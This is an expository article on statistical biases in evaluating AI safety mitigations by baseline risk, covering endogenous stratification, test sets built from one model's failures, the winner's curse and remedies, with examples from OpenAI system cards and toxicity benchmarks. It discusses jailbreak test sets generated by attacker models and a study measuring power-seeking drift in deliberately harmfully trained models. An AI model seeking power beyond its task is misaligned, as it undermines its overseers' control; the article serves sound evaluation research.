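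Abadie and colleagues call this endogenous stratification, because the outcomes that define the groups also go into the estimate of the effect. Suppose a man in the control group of a job-training experiment earns unusually little because he breaks his leg. His low earnings pull down the formula's prediction for people like him, which makes him more likely to land in the group with low predicted earnings. The treated people's luck doesn't affect the predictions, because the researchers fitted the formula only to the controls. The low group therefore contains too many unlucky controls, which makes training look better than it is, while the high group contains too many lucky controls, which makes training look worse than it is.

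As with low predicted earnings, the bias makes the cases that seem to need the most help appear to gain too much, but here those are the prompts with high predicted rates of harmful answers. They include too many prompts on which the reference model gave more harmful answers than usual by chance. The bias therefore exaggerates a mitigation's benefit at high risk and hides it at low risk, where a useful mitigation may even appear to increase harm.

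The bias is larger when the formula uses many characteristics and few people, because it then fits more of the luck. Abadie and colleagues simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and the outcome had a standard deviation of 10. This was the average false benefit in the third of people with the lowest predicted outcomes:

| People in the experiment | 10 characteristics | 40 characteristics |
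|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The World Bank's *Endogenous stratification*, a short guide for researchers, warns that the bias can still be substantial with about 1,000 people. An error of 0.8 is 8% of a standard deviation, and many real effects are not much bigger.

Sorting prompts by their own answers is the extreme case of this overfitting. It is like using a formula with a separate characteristic for every prompt, so each new prompt adds its own random variation for the formula to fit. This is why a larger test set didn't help in the earlier example, although a larger experiment helps here.

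#### Job training and class size

Abadie and colleagues tested two remedies. Leave-one-out estimation predicts each untreated person's outcome from a formula fitted to all the other untreated people, so that person's own outcome doesn't affect the prediction. Repeated split-sample estimation randomly divides the untreated people into two halves, fits the formula to one half, and compares the treated people only with the other. It repeats this with many random splits and averages the results.

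They applied both to a US experiment that offered job training to 1,681 men and withheld it from 849 others. The men in the first group earned an average of $1,516 more over 30 months. Here are the estimated effects by predicted earnings:

| Method | Lowest third | Middle third | Highest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous stratification | $2,380 | −$719 | $2,397 |
| Leave-one-out | $574 | $35 | $3,647 |
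| Repeated split-sample | $789 | $254 | $3,569 |
| Sorting by earnings before the experiment | $1,279 | −$68 | $3,972 |

With the first method, the effect was statistically significant only in the lowest third, which suggests that training helped the men who most needed it. With each of the other three methods, the effect was significant only in the highest third. The last row is a useful check because the experiment can't have affected what the men earned before it began.

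The standard errors were above $1,000 in every group, so the table alone doesn't prove that the first method was wrong. Abadie and colleagues obtained better evidence by simulating 10,000 versions of the experiment in which training had no effect. Endogenous stratification produced an average estimated gain of $1,018 in the lowest third and an average estimated loss of $1,082 in the highest. Leave-one-out reduced these errors to less than $100, and repeated splitting reduced them to about $20 or less.

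The second experiment randomly assigned 3,764 kindergarten pupils in Tennessee to small or regular classes. Small classes raised maths scores by 0.17 standard deviations on average. With endogenous stratification, the estimated effects were a gain of 0.37 for the lowest third and a loss of 0.13 for the highest third, both statistically significant. With repeated splitting, the gain was 0.32 and the loss was 0.05, and the loss was no longer significant. A pattern found with endogenous stratification can therefore be partly real, since the larger benefit for weak pupils remained even though the apparent harm to strong pupils largely disappeared.

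Other researchers had reported similar patterns. A 2011 study of a Wisconsin grant for college students found that the grant had no overall effect on enrolment. But the grant seemed to raise enrolment after three years by 17 percentage points among the students most likely to drop out, and to lower it by 15 points among those least likely to. The researchers called these findings exploratory, but several education publications covered them. Their next working paper on the grant left out the estimates. Some of the difference may have been real, but the bias would produce the same pattern of gains at one end and similar losses at the other.

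Both remedies have weaknesses. A single random split removes the bias but wastes half the control group. In the job-training simulation, its typical error in the lowest third was $1,501, no better than the biased method's $1,492. Averaging 100 splits cut this to $1,032. Leave-one-out can fail when the score has only a few possible values. A formula that uses only race, sex and eligibility for free lunches gives just eight scores, so many pupils are exactly on the boundary between two groups. Removing a pupil's own result then moves the pupil to one side or the other, depending on that result. A prompt score based only on topic and language could have the same problem.

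### Prompts that one model failed

Fresh answers would remove the false pattern in the zero-effect example, but not one caused by a test set that a developer built from one model's failures. Suppose an old model always fails on 100 of 1,000 prompts and never fails on the rest. A new model also always fails on 100 and never on the rest, and 60 of them are the same prompts. The two models are equally safe across the 1,000 prompts, but each fails on 40 that the other passes.

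If the developer builds a test from the old model's 100 failures, the old model fails on all of them and the new one fails on 60, so the new model looks 40 percentage points better. If the developer had used the new model's failures instead, the old model would look 40 points better. Sampling noise doesn't cause either result, because both models respond to a given prompt the same way every time.

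The improvement on those 40 prompts is real, and a developer who wants to know whether specific problems have gone away should measure it. But it doesn't show that the new model is safer in general, because the model's 40 new failures are among the 900 prompts that the developer left out.

Testing all 1,000 prompts would reveal the new failures. On the 100 prompts that the old model failed, the failure rate would fall from 100% to 60%, and on the other 900 it would rise from 0% to 4.4%. The overall rate would stay at 10%. Sorting by the old model's risk would still make the new model look better on high-risk prompts and worse on low-risk ones, but readers could see both changes.

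How much this matters depends on how similar the models are. Chang and colleagues found correlations of 0.984 for models that share a pretrained model and 0.811 for models pretrained separately on the same data, which can be used for a rough estimate. Suppose the two models have the same average and spread of failure rates, and the relation between them is roughly a straight line. A prompt that is 40 points riskier than average for one model will then, on average, be about 39 points riskier than average for the other if they share a pretrained model, and about 32 points if they were pretrained separately. Selection is therefore a minor problem when a developer adds safety training to an existing model, but a larger one when comparing a new generation with the last.

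These figures probably understate the problem for prompts written to defeat a particular model. An attacker who tries hundreds of wordings and keeps the ones that work is searching for weaknesses specific to that model.

#### Evidence from older benchmarks

Phang, Chen and colleagues studied this kind of selection before chatbots were common, in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021). They took four tests of language understanding and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen "adversary" model. To identify these questions, they trained simple classifiers on the adversary's internal representation of each question and dropped those the classifiers usually answered correctly. They repeated this with 18 adversaries and scored all 18 models on the questions that remained.

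The filtered tests were harder for nearly every model, but especially for the adversary, the model used to filter them. The adversary's rank among the 18 models almost always fell, and it never rose. The rankings of the other models also changed with the choice of adversary. On one test, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. The scores were so close that a few questions could change a model's rank.

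People who write difficult questions can cause the same problem. For two rounds of a test called ANLI, people wrote questions to fool the model RoBERTa-Large. RoBERTa-Large later scored well below chance on those questions, while most other models scored at about chance. Phang and colleagues are more cautious about this result because they had only a few such tests to examine. All their models are small and old by current standards, and the tasks were unrelated to safety, but the mechanism doesn't depend on model size or subject matter.

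They also found that filtering with stronger adversaries kept more of the questions on which human labellers had disagreed. Some of these may have been ambiguous or mislabelled. In a safety evaluation, selecting prompts on which the model appeared to fail could similarly favour prompts whose answers the grader tends to misjudge. Collecting new answers wouldn't remove those mistakes if the same grader labelled the answers. If the new model writes in a different style, the grader may stop making the mistakes, and the model will seem to have improved when it hasn't.

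#### The GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI says it built its main benchmarks for GPT-6 Astra this way, around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. The same caution applies to the results it published in October 2025 on sensitive conversations.

OpenAI chose its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) even more deliberately, by telling attacker models to write prompts that would defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused fewer of these than Astra did, which OpenAI calls "expected" because of how it made the prompts. The difference in scores therefore overstates Astra's improvement by an unknown amount, though its training may well have made it much more robust.

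Half the prompts in each of these jailbreak tests came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This is a good check on whether Astra learned to resist only the attackers it trained against. But it doesn't remove the advantage Astra gets from the choice of prompts, because OpenAI generated the whole set to defeat earlier models.

A second jailbreak test is fairer because its attackers converse with each model and adjust their strategy to its answers, so each model faces attacks adapted to its own weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is stronger evidence that it is more robust. Astra may still have some advantage, since OpenAI derived the attackers from its own earlier exercises, and they may start with tactics that worked on older models.

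### Remedies and their limits

#### Separate answers for sorting and estimating

The simplest remedy for sampling noise is to sort prompts with one set of answers and measure the effect with another. A developer could collect ten answers to each prompt from the reference model, use five to form the groups, and the other five to measure the model's failure rate in each group. In the zero-effect example, both models would then have an expected failure rate of 20% in every group.

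To avoid wasting data, the developer can swap the two sets of five and average the results, or repeat the analysis with other random splits. Splitting the data is easier here than in the experiments that Abadie and colleagues studied, where each person had only one outcome, so the researchers had to split the people instead.

The estimates are correct for the groups the developer formed, but sorting puts some low-risk prompts in the high-risk group by chance and leaves some high-risk prompts out of it. The true difference in risk between the groups is therefore smaller than it would be with a perfect sort, and so is any real difference in benefit. Collecting more answers for the sorting step reduces this problem. The procedure does not correct for a test set that consists of one model's failures.

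#### A score from somewhere else

An external risk score avoids both problems if it comes from data unrelated to either model. *Graphing and reporting heterogeneous treatment effects through reference classes* recommends such a score for clinical trials where possible, and the difficulty estimates from other models described earlier could serve the same purpose for prompts. In the example with 1,000 prompts, a score from unrelated models might put the 60 shared failures in the high-risk group. It would not systematically rank the 40 prompts that only the old model fails above the 40 that only the new model fails, so the two models would look equally safe at every level of risk.

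It is hard to find scoring models that are sufficiently unrelated to the reference model. Earlier models by the same developer may share its weaknesses, so a score based on them may bring back some of the bias. A score from very different models may predict the reference model's failures poorly, in which case the groups will barely differ in risk.

Researchers who don't have an external risk score can fit one to both treatment groups together. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* does this with matched patients, so that the score doesn't fit chance variation in one group more closely than in the other. The closest equivalent for prompts is to sort them by the total number of harmful answers from both models. If the mitigation does nothing, the two models are interchangeable and this sorting creates no false pattern.

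Sorting prompts by their average failure rate across the models with and without the mitigation can mislead when the mitigation works. Suppose every prompt in a group has a baseline risk of 60%, and the mitigation eliminates the risk for half of them but does nothing for the rest. The average failure rate is then 30% for the first half and 60% for the second. A developer who sorted by this average would conclude that the mitigation works perfectly at moderate risk and fails at high risk, although every prompt had the same baseline risk. A score based on broad characteristics of many prompts is less vulnerable to this error than a count of each prompt's own failures.

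#### Prompts chosen without looking at either model

A developer can avoid favouring the new model by drawing prompts at random from real use, or by using a set that someone wrote without testing it on either model. But random sampling may take a very large number of prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 has a high baseline risk, a random sample of 10,000 will contain only about ten, too few to measure the effect at high risk. Choosing more prompts from dangerous topics would help, as long as the developer chose them by their content and not by how a model answered.

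Another option is to run both models on the same large pool and keep every prompt that either one failed. In the earlier example this gives 140 prompts, and each model fails on 100 of them. The comparison is fair because neither model failed on any of the 860 discarded prompts. However, each model's 71% failure rate on the remaining prompts greatly overstates its 10% rate in the whole pool. If answers vary between attempts, the developer also needs to generate new answers to the remaining prompts.

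#### Shrinkage

Shrinkage corrects an extreme measurement by moving it towards the average. A simple version is

adjusted risk = w × observed rate + (1 − w) × average rate

where w is the share of the variation in observed rates that comes from real differences between prompts rather than sampling noise. In the zero-effect example there are no real differences, so w is zero and every prompt's adjusted risk is 20%.

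Now suppose that the average risk is still 20%, but the true risks vary about as much as the noise from taking five answers. Then w is one half. A prompt with no harmful answers gets an adjusted risk of 10%, and one with five harmful answers out of five gets 60%. If the developer skipped this adjustment, a mitigation that did nothing would seem to lower the second prompt's risk by 40 points, from 100% to 60%.

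This formula works well only if the true risks have a suitable distribution. Suppose 90% of prompts have no risk at all and the other 10% have a risk of 50%. Any prompt that gets two harmful answers out of five must be one of the risky ones, so its true risk is 50%. But w is about 0.82 here and the average rate is 5%, so the formula reduces the observed 40% to 34%, which is further from the true 50%. Safety evaluations may often look like this, with many prompts near zero risk and a few that regularly get harmful answers. A more flexible model of the distribution would do better, but it needs more data.

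The average in the formula must also come from the full pool of prompts. A developer who keeps only the prompts on which the reference model failed, and shrinks their failure rates towards the average for those prompts, will still overstate the baseline risk. Even perfect shrinkage only recovers the reference model's true risk, so it can't remove the effect of selecting prompts on which that model is unusually weak.

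### Testing the analysis on a model that hasn't changed

A null test measures a difference that is known to be zero. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used one to check a method for detecting whether further training had made a model less safe. He asked 40 versions of two models the same questions twice and compared each version's two sets of answers. On questions about whether a model would seek more power or resources than its task required, the two sets typically differed by about three percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

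Kaplan's test compared overall averages, which would also look fine in the zero-effect example. To check an analysis by baseline risk, a developer needs to run all of it, including the sorting. The developer collects two sets of answers from the reference model, labels the second set "mitigated", and compares them within each risk group. In the example, the mitigation would appear to improve the high-risk group by 25 points and worsen the zero-failure group by 20. Since both sets came from the same model, the analysis must be wrong.

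Subtracting these false effects would correct the original results. It would leave the difference between the reference model's second set of answers and the new model's answers, within the groups of prompts that the developer formed with the first set. This is the same as using one set of the reference model's answers to sort the prompts and another to estimate the effect.

A null test also shows how small an effect the evaluation could detect. Kaplan's set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of about 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. If a developer split those requests into four risk groups, each would have about nine, and only very large differences between groups would be detectable. Most of the noise on Kaplan's questions came from the models' randomness and only 2% to 16% from the grader, so more questions would have helped more than a better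 grader.

Comparing the reference model with itself can't reveal the problem of selected failures. On the 100 prompts it always failed, the model would fail every time in both sets of answers, so the analysis would pass. A tougher test would use a second model, trained from scratch in the same way but with different random choices. Any apparent improvement on the first model's failures would show how much the selection contributes to the pattern. Few developers could afford this for their largest models, but they could try it with small ones.

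### The winner's curse

The same bias appears when developers choose between mitigations. Suppose a developer writes 20 versions of a safety instruction and tests each on the same 500 prompts. Every prompt has a 5% chance of producing a harmful output under every version, so all the versions are equally good. The best-scoring version will still have a harmful-output rate of about 3.3% on average, purely by luck. If the developer reports that score, the instruction will seem to prevent a third of the harmful outputs that a typical version allows.

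Statisticians call this the winner's curse, because the winner of a noisy contest usually looks better than it is. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) describes the same problem in choosing instructions for a model that labels text. The search can overfit even though the model's internal parameters never change, because choosing an instruction by its score biases that score. Sorting prompts by risk causes the same kind of error, though it doesn't train a model either.

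Kaplan's study may contain an example of the winner's curse. He tested seven kinds of behaviour in a preliminary run and chose the two with the clearest changes for further study. On one of them, power-seeking, harmful training had lowered the rate of good answers by about 18 percentage points. When he wrote new questions, the drop was 12 points. The first estimate was very imprecise (its interval ran from about 7 to 30 points), so chance alone could explain the difference. But a smaller drop on new questions is also what we would expect from the winner's curse, and writing those questions was the right way to check.

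*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a remedy that resembles repeated split-sample estimation. After a developer has searched for good instructions and chosen a shortlist, the method repeatedly splits a separate pool of test questions in two. It uses one part to set the weight of each candidate and the other to measure performance with those weights, then averages the results over all the splits. In experiments on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the winner's score could be too optimistic, and correcting it sometimes changed the conclusion about whether the tuned instructions were better than the default ones.

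Analysing results by baseline risk can introduce both biases at once. Suppose a developer tries several mitigations and keeps the one that most reduces the failure rate on the reference model's worst prompts. Sorting the prompts overstates their failure rate under the reference model, and selecting the best result understates their failure rate under the chosen mitigation. To correct both errors, the developer needs to collect new answers from the reference model and test the chosen mitigation on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

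## What do published results show about where safety training helps?

A search found no study that compares a model before and after safety training across groups of prompts sorted by baseline risk. Published studies instead sort prompts by topic, apparent intent or offensiveness, so their results are only indirect evidence.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, came closest. They sampled 64 answers to each of 5,000 jailbreak prompts from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and three automatic graders voted on whether each answer was harmful. These are the baseline risks they measured:

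| Share of the 64 answers that were harmful | Prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 2,607 |
| Under 5% | 741 |
| 5% to 10% | 502 |
| 10% to 20% | 339 |
| 20% to 40% | 370 |
| 40% to 60% | 197 |
| 60% to 80% | 124 |
| 80% or more | 120 |

They used these measurements to choose training examples. They trained one version of the model on the riskier half of the prompts that sometimes got harmful answers, and another on a random half. For some versions, they added harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, to limit over-refusal. But they reported only average results on separate test sets. To learn where the training helped, they would have needed to sample new answers to prompts left out of training and compare the models at each level of risk.

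The averages still allow a rough comparison between test sets. These are the results of training on the riskier half with harmless prompts mixed in:

| Model and test set | Harmful before | Harmful after | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, ClearHarm | 1.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 points | 91% |
| 8B, WildGuardMix | 3.2% | 2.9% | 0.3 points | 9% |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 11.5% | 5.1% | 6.4 points | 56% |
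| 3B, WildGuardMix | 6.5% | 1.8% | 4.7 points | 72% |
| 3B, ClearHarm | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0 points | 100% |
| 3B, WildJailbreak | 20.1% | 3.4% | 16.7 points | 83% |

For both models, the absolute reduction was largest on WildJailbreak, which had the highest failure rate. The relative reduction was largest on ClearHarm, a set of plainly harmful requests. The training prompts came from the same collection as WildJailbreak, which favored a larger reduction on that benchmark.

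Training on the riskier half also worked better than training on a random half. With harmless prompts mixed in, WildJailbreak failure rates were 7.9% and 6.8% after training on the random half, and 5.1% and 3.4% after training on the riskier half. This result is useful for choosing training data, but it doesn't show which prompts became safer.

### OpenAI's update of October 2025

The most detailed results from a widely used product are for GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated it to respond better to people in distress. The update focused on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on AI.

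OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the version of August 15 in 13 categories. OpenAI gives the share of answers that did not break its policies, and subtracting this from 100% gives the failure rate:

| Category | August | October | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new test) | 72.7% | 7.4% | 65.3 points | 90% |
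| Emotional reliance (new test) | 49.3% | 2.4% | 46.9 points | 95% |
| Threatening harassment | 34.7% | 29.4% | 5.3 points | 15% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 28.0% | 20.0% | 8.0 points | 29% |
| Threatening hate | 22.0% | 20.9% | 1.1 points | 5% |
| Violent wrongdoing | 21.8% | 16.6% | 5.2 points | 24% |
| Sexual exploitation | 21.5% | 9.0% | 12.5 points | 58% |
| Non-violent hate | 20.0% | 14.7% | 5.3 points | 27% |
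| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 8.5 points | 44% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 5.9 points | 47% |
| Personal data | 12.4% | 9.2% | 3.2 points | 26% |
| Sexual content about minors | 9.4% | 4.1% | 5.3 points | 56% |
| Extremism | 6.7% | 7.5% | −0.8 points | −12% |

The update appears to have helped most where the old model failed most. Across the 13 categories, the August failure rate correlates with both the absolute reduction (0.92) and the relative reduction (0.65).

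Nearly all of this comes from the first two rows. Without them, the correlations fall to 0.39 and −0.05. The five riskiest of the remaining 11 categories had an average relative reduction of 26%, compared with 32% for the five least risky. Threatening harassment had the highest failure rate of the 11 but one of the smallest relative reductions.

OpenAI created the mental health and emotional reliance tests after it launched the August model. It built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, which exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI built its tests for the other categories in the same way, but before the August model existed, so they are less likely to focus on that model's weaknesses.

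The update also targeted both categories. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in each area, then used them to teach the model and track its progress. One would therefore expect successful training to produce a large gain on these tests, whatever the baseline risk.

The self-harm categories help separate these explanations, because OpenAI targeted them too but already had tests for them. Their relative reductions were 44% and 47%, compared with an average of 25% for the nine categories outside the three target areas. Whether OpenAI targeted a category may therefore predict its relative reduction better than its August failure rate does. Targeting does not fully explain the reductions, though, because the two sexual categories improved more than the self-harm ones.

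The addendum doesn't give confidence intervals or the number of prompts in each category. If each category had 500 prompts, a change of up to about three points in the extremism rate could easily be due to chance, so the update may not have made the model worse in that category.

#### Categories are not prompts

Even a clear pattern across categories might not hold across prompts. Suppose half the prompts in one category have a baseline risk of 80%, which training lowers to 60%, and half have a risk of 20%, which it lowers to zero. In another category, half the prompts have a risk of 20%, which training doesn't change, and half have a risk of 4%, which it lowers to zero. Training then reduces the average risk by 40% in the first category and by only 17% in the second, which has the lower baseline risk, but within each category it gives the lower-risk prompts the larger percentage reduction.

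The failure rate falls from 50% to 30% in the first category, a relative reduction of 40%, and from 12% to 10% in the second, a relative reduction of 17%. Within both categories, the relative reduction is far larger on the safer prompts, but a reader who saw only the category averages would conclude that training worked better at high risk.

#### The jailbreak results

OpenAI also inserted known jailbreaks into prompts about four groups of topics. These results have attracted less attention than the mental health figures, but their pattern is more regular:

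| Topics | August | October | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 3.3% | 1.9% | 1.4 points | 42% |
| Sexual content | 4.6% | 3.1% | 1.5 points | 33% |
| Violence | 5.8% | 3.2% | 2.6 points | 45% |
| Non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% | 3.1 points | 42% |

The absolute reduction rises with the August failure rate, while the relative reduction stays around 40%. A constant risk ratio would produce this pattern, but with only four groups, all with low failure rates, a constant odds ratio would fit just as well.

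OpenAI's tests with images had too few failures to be informative. The August model failed on at most 1.8% of the prompts in each category, and the rates then changed by less than one percentage point in either direction.

### Real traffic and clinicians' ratings

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) adds two other kinds of evidence for the three areas that the update targeted. OpenAI estimated how much the rate of undesired responses fell in real ChatGPT traffic. It also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to rate more than 1,800 responses to difficult conversations. These are the relative reductions:

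| Area | Automatic tests, against August GPT-5 | Real traffic, against August GPT-5 | Clinicians, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 94% | 80% | 42% |

The first column comes from automatic scores on more than 1,000 conversations in each area. On the self-harm test, the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%. The mental health and emotional reliance scores closely match those in the addendum, so they probably come from the same tests.

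The traffic estimates are good evidence that the update did more than fix a list of selected failures. But failures involving mental health and emotional reliance fell less in traffic than on the tests. Selection is one possible reason. Another is that the training may have worked less well on real conversations, which are less extreme than those in the tests. For self-harm, the traffic estimate also includes the effect of other safeguards that OpenAI introduced around the same time.

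These estimates are uncertain because the conversations are rare. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in about 0.01% of messages, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms to find enough of the real cases. OpenAI also doesn't give the failure rates behind the reductions. A fall from 2% to 0.7% and one from 60% to 21% would both count as a 65% reduction, so readers can't tell from the traffic figures whether the absolute reduction was larger where the old model failed more.

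The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, an earlier model, while the automatic graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The smaller reduction the clinicians found therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they rated the new model less favorably than the graders did. If GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August version did, the clinicians' reduction would be smaller even if they and the graders agreed on every response.

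Errors in the clinicians' judgments could also make the reduction look smaller than it is. The clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. If each misjudged 15% of responses at random, whether good or bad, two of them would agree about 75% of the time. A true fall in the failure rate from 50% to 5% would then be measured as a fall from 50% to 18.5%, a relative reduction of 63% instead of 90%. The clinicians' figures therefore neither refute the automatic ones nor confirm their size.

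### Benign, dual-use and malicious requests

OpenAI's safe-completions paper of August 2025 sorts prompts by apparent intent. Dual-use prompts, such as many questions about biology or computer security, could serve a good or a bad purpose. Older safety training taught models either to comply or to refuse depending on the user's apparent intent, which made them easy to mislead. OpenAI's o3 refused to specify a circuit for igniting a pyrotechnic when the wording sounded suspicious, but answered in full when the same question was worded like an engineering problem.

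Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. For each answer, the training reward is

reward = helpfulness × safety

where both scores run from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer earns nothing however helpful it is, while a mild violation loses only part of the reward. A refusal can still score well if it explains itself and suggests a safe alternative.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic. OpenAI sampled four answers to each prompt from each model, and a reasoning model graded them. The reasoning model also labelled the intent of each prompt, without access to the answers. It tended to err towards "malicious", so the malicious group probably includes some dual-use requests.

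Both models in each comparison had received safety training, so the results show where one kind of safety training works better than another. In the controlled pair, which differed only in the safety training, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same on benign and malicious prompts. In the production pair, GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and ten on malicious ones.

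The gain on malicious prompts probably came mostly from other differences between o3 and GPT-5, because it did not appear in the controlled pair. The gain on dual-use prompts appeared in both comparisons, so it is better evidence for the training method. It also makes sense, because a rule based on intent is most likely to go wrong on dual-use requests.

This still doesn't establish that the method helps most at high baseline risk. Dual-use prompts can have low or high failure rates, and the paper shows the rates by intent in a bar chart, with numbers for only some of the gains. A nine-point gain could be a fall from 12% to 3% (a 75% relative reduction) or from 50% to 41% (an 18% relative reduction).

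#### Milder failures

Safe completions also seem to make the remaining failures less serious. OpenAI tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, some of them harmless. Among the answers that broke the rules, 42.7% of o3's could cause moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking also broke the rules less often, so its overall rate of answers that could cause moderate or high harm must have been at least 65% lower.

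The share of unsafe answers that are serious can fall even if a model gives just as many seriously unsafe answers as before. This can happen when the model starts giving partial answers where it used to refuse, which may add many mild failures. But OpenAI also measured severity across all answers to its main set of prompts, and the share of seriously unsafe answers fell there too.

Human reviewers found a similar pattern on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They applied their own standards of safety instead of OpenAI's policy.

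| Pair | All unsafe answers | Relative reduction | Relative reduction in clearly unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 13% to 10% | 23% | 33% |
| Production | 15% to 10% | 33% | 50% |

The first two columns count answers that reviewers rated either unsafe or borderline unsafe. The last column counts only those rated unsafe. In both pairs, the new training had a larger relative effect on clearly unsafe answers. However, the severity of an answer can differ from the baseline risk of its prompt, because a prompt with a high baseline risk may produce only mild failures.

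### Percentage gains without a baseline

In May 2026, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to notice danger that emerges gradually, either within a long conversation or across several. To track danger across conversations, it introduced "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of serious risk that the model can consult later. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains with GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

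It would be a mistake to infer that the update worked three times as well for suicide and self-harm as for harm to others in long conversations. OpenAI doesn't state how often the old system responded safely. If the gains are relative, they could correspond to very different falls in the failure rate:

| Reported gain | Safe responses before (assumed) | Safe responses after | Failures | Relative reduction in failures |
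|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30% | 80% to 70% | 13% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 40% to 10% | 75% |
| 16% | 30% | 35% | 70% to 65% | 7% |
| 16% | 80% | 93% | 20% to 7% | 64% |

The 16% gain could therefore be the more impressive one. A rate can't exceed 100%, so if the 50% gain is relative, at least a third of the old responses failed. If OpenAI meant percentage points, at least half did. Either way, the tests were hard, as OpenAI says it intended.

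The mitigation seems to have made a real difference, but we can't tell from the four gains whether it worked better where the baseline risk was high or where it was low. OpenAI could make this clear by publishing the four baseline rates.

### Toxic and non-toxic prompts

Researchers were reporting a mitigation's effect separately for more and less dangerous prompts before ChatGPT was released. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) collected 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and asked language models to continue them. They scored both the prompts and the continuations with Perspective API, an automatic tool that estimates whether a comment is rude enough to drive people out of a discussion. About 22,000 prompts counted as toxic.

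They then tried several ways of making GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, less toxic. One of the most effective was to train it further on non-toxic web text. This table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic:

| Prompts | Before | After | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 88% | 59% | 29 points | 33% | 0.20 |
| Non-toxic | 48% | 23% | 25 points | 52% | 0.32 |

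The effect was slightly larger on toxic prompts in absolute terms and also larger on them on the odds scale, but it was clearly larger on non-toxic prompts in relative terms.

Counting prompts with at least one toxic continuation also distorts the comparison. Suppose every prompt within a group has the same risk per continuation. Then a rate of 88% over 25 continuations implies a risk of 8.1% per continuation, and 59% implies 3.5%, a relative reduction of 57%. For non-toxic prompts, the risk per continuation falls from 2.6% to 1.0%, a reduction of 60%. Real prompts differ within each group, so these numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the gap between 33% and 52% could come almost entirely from how Gehman and colleagues counted failures.

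A filter produced a larger difference. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) had a model write up to four continuations and kept the first that passed a toxicity classifier, or the least toxic if none passed. The share of prompts with at least one toxic result in 25 attempts fell from 87% to 31% for toxic prompts and from 44% to 5% for non-toxic ones. Under the same simplifying assumption, the relative reduction in toxic results per attempt was 81% for toxic prompts and 91% for non-toxic ones.

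The filter's design gives a reason to expect this. Even a perfect classifier fails when all four continuations are toxic, so a prompt with baseline risk p ends up with a risk of p⁴. A risk of 10% falls to 0.01%, but a risk of 90% falls only to 66%. Few prompts in this test had risks that high, so the classifier's mistakes probably mattered too.

Some of the toxicity measured after mitigation may have been false alarms. Welbl and colleagues found that after strong mitigation, human raters often disagreed with the automatic tool when it gave a continuation a high toxicity score.

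#### Training with human feedback

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) tested a method closer to modern safety training. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, on human ratings and compared it with GPT-3 on 5,000 of these prompts, chosen to cover the range of toxicity evenly. InstructGPT was generally less toxic than GPT-3 when instructed to use respectful language, but not without such instructions. When instructed to use biased language, it wrote very toxic text even after mild prompts. The training had mainly taught the model to follow instructions, so its effect on safety depended more on the instructions than on the toxicity of the prompt.

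In the same paper, InstructGPT gave more truthful answers than GPT-3 on a set of trick questions, some of which the test's creators had chosen because GPT-3 got them wrong. This selection slightly favoured InstructGPT. Without those questions, the improvement was a couple of percentage points smaller, though still significant.

#### What has changed since

Non-toxic prompts have become much less useful for measuring progress. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for half of them, but *DecodingTrust* (2023) reported a figure of around 1% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. At that rate, no mitigation can produce a large absolute reduction, and measuring a relative reduction takes a very large sample. Developers now use harder tests, such as jailbreaks and conversations that earlier models handled badly.

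*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models generally gave non-toxic responses to non-toxic prompts, but Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 produced toxic output in response to toxic prompts with a probability above 98%.

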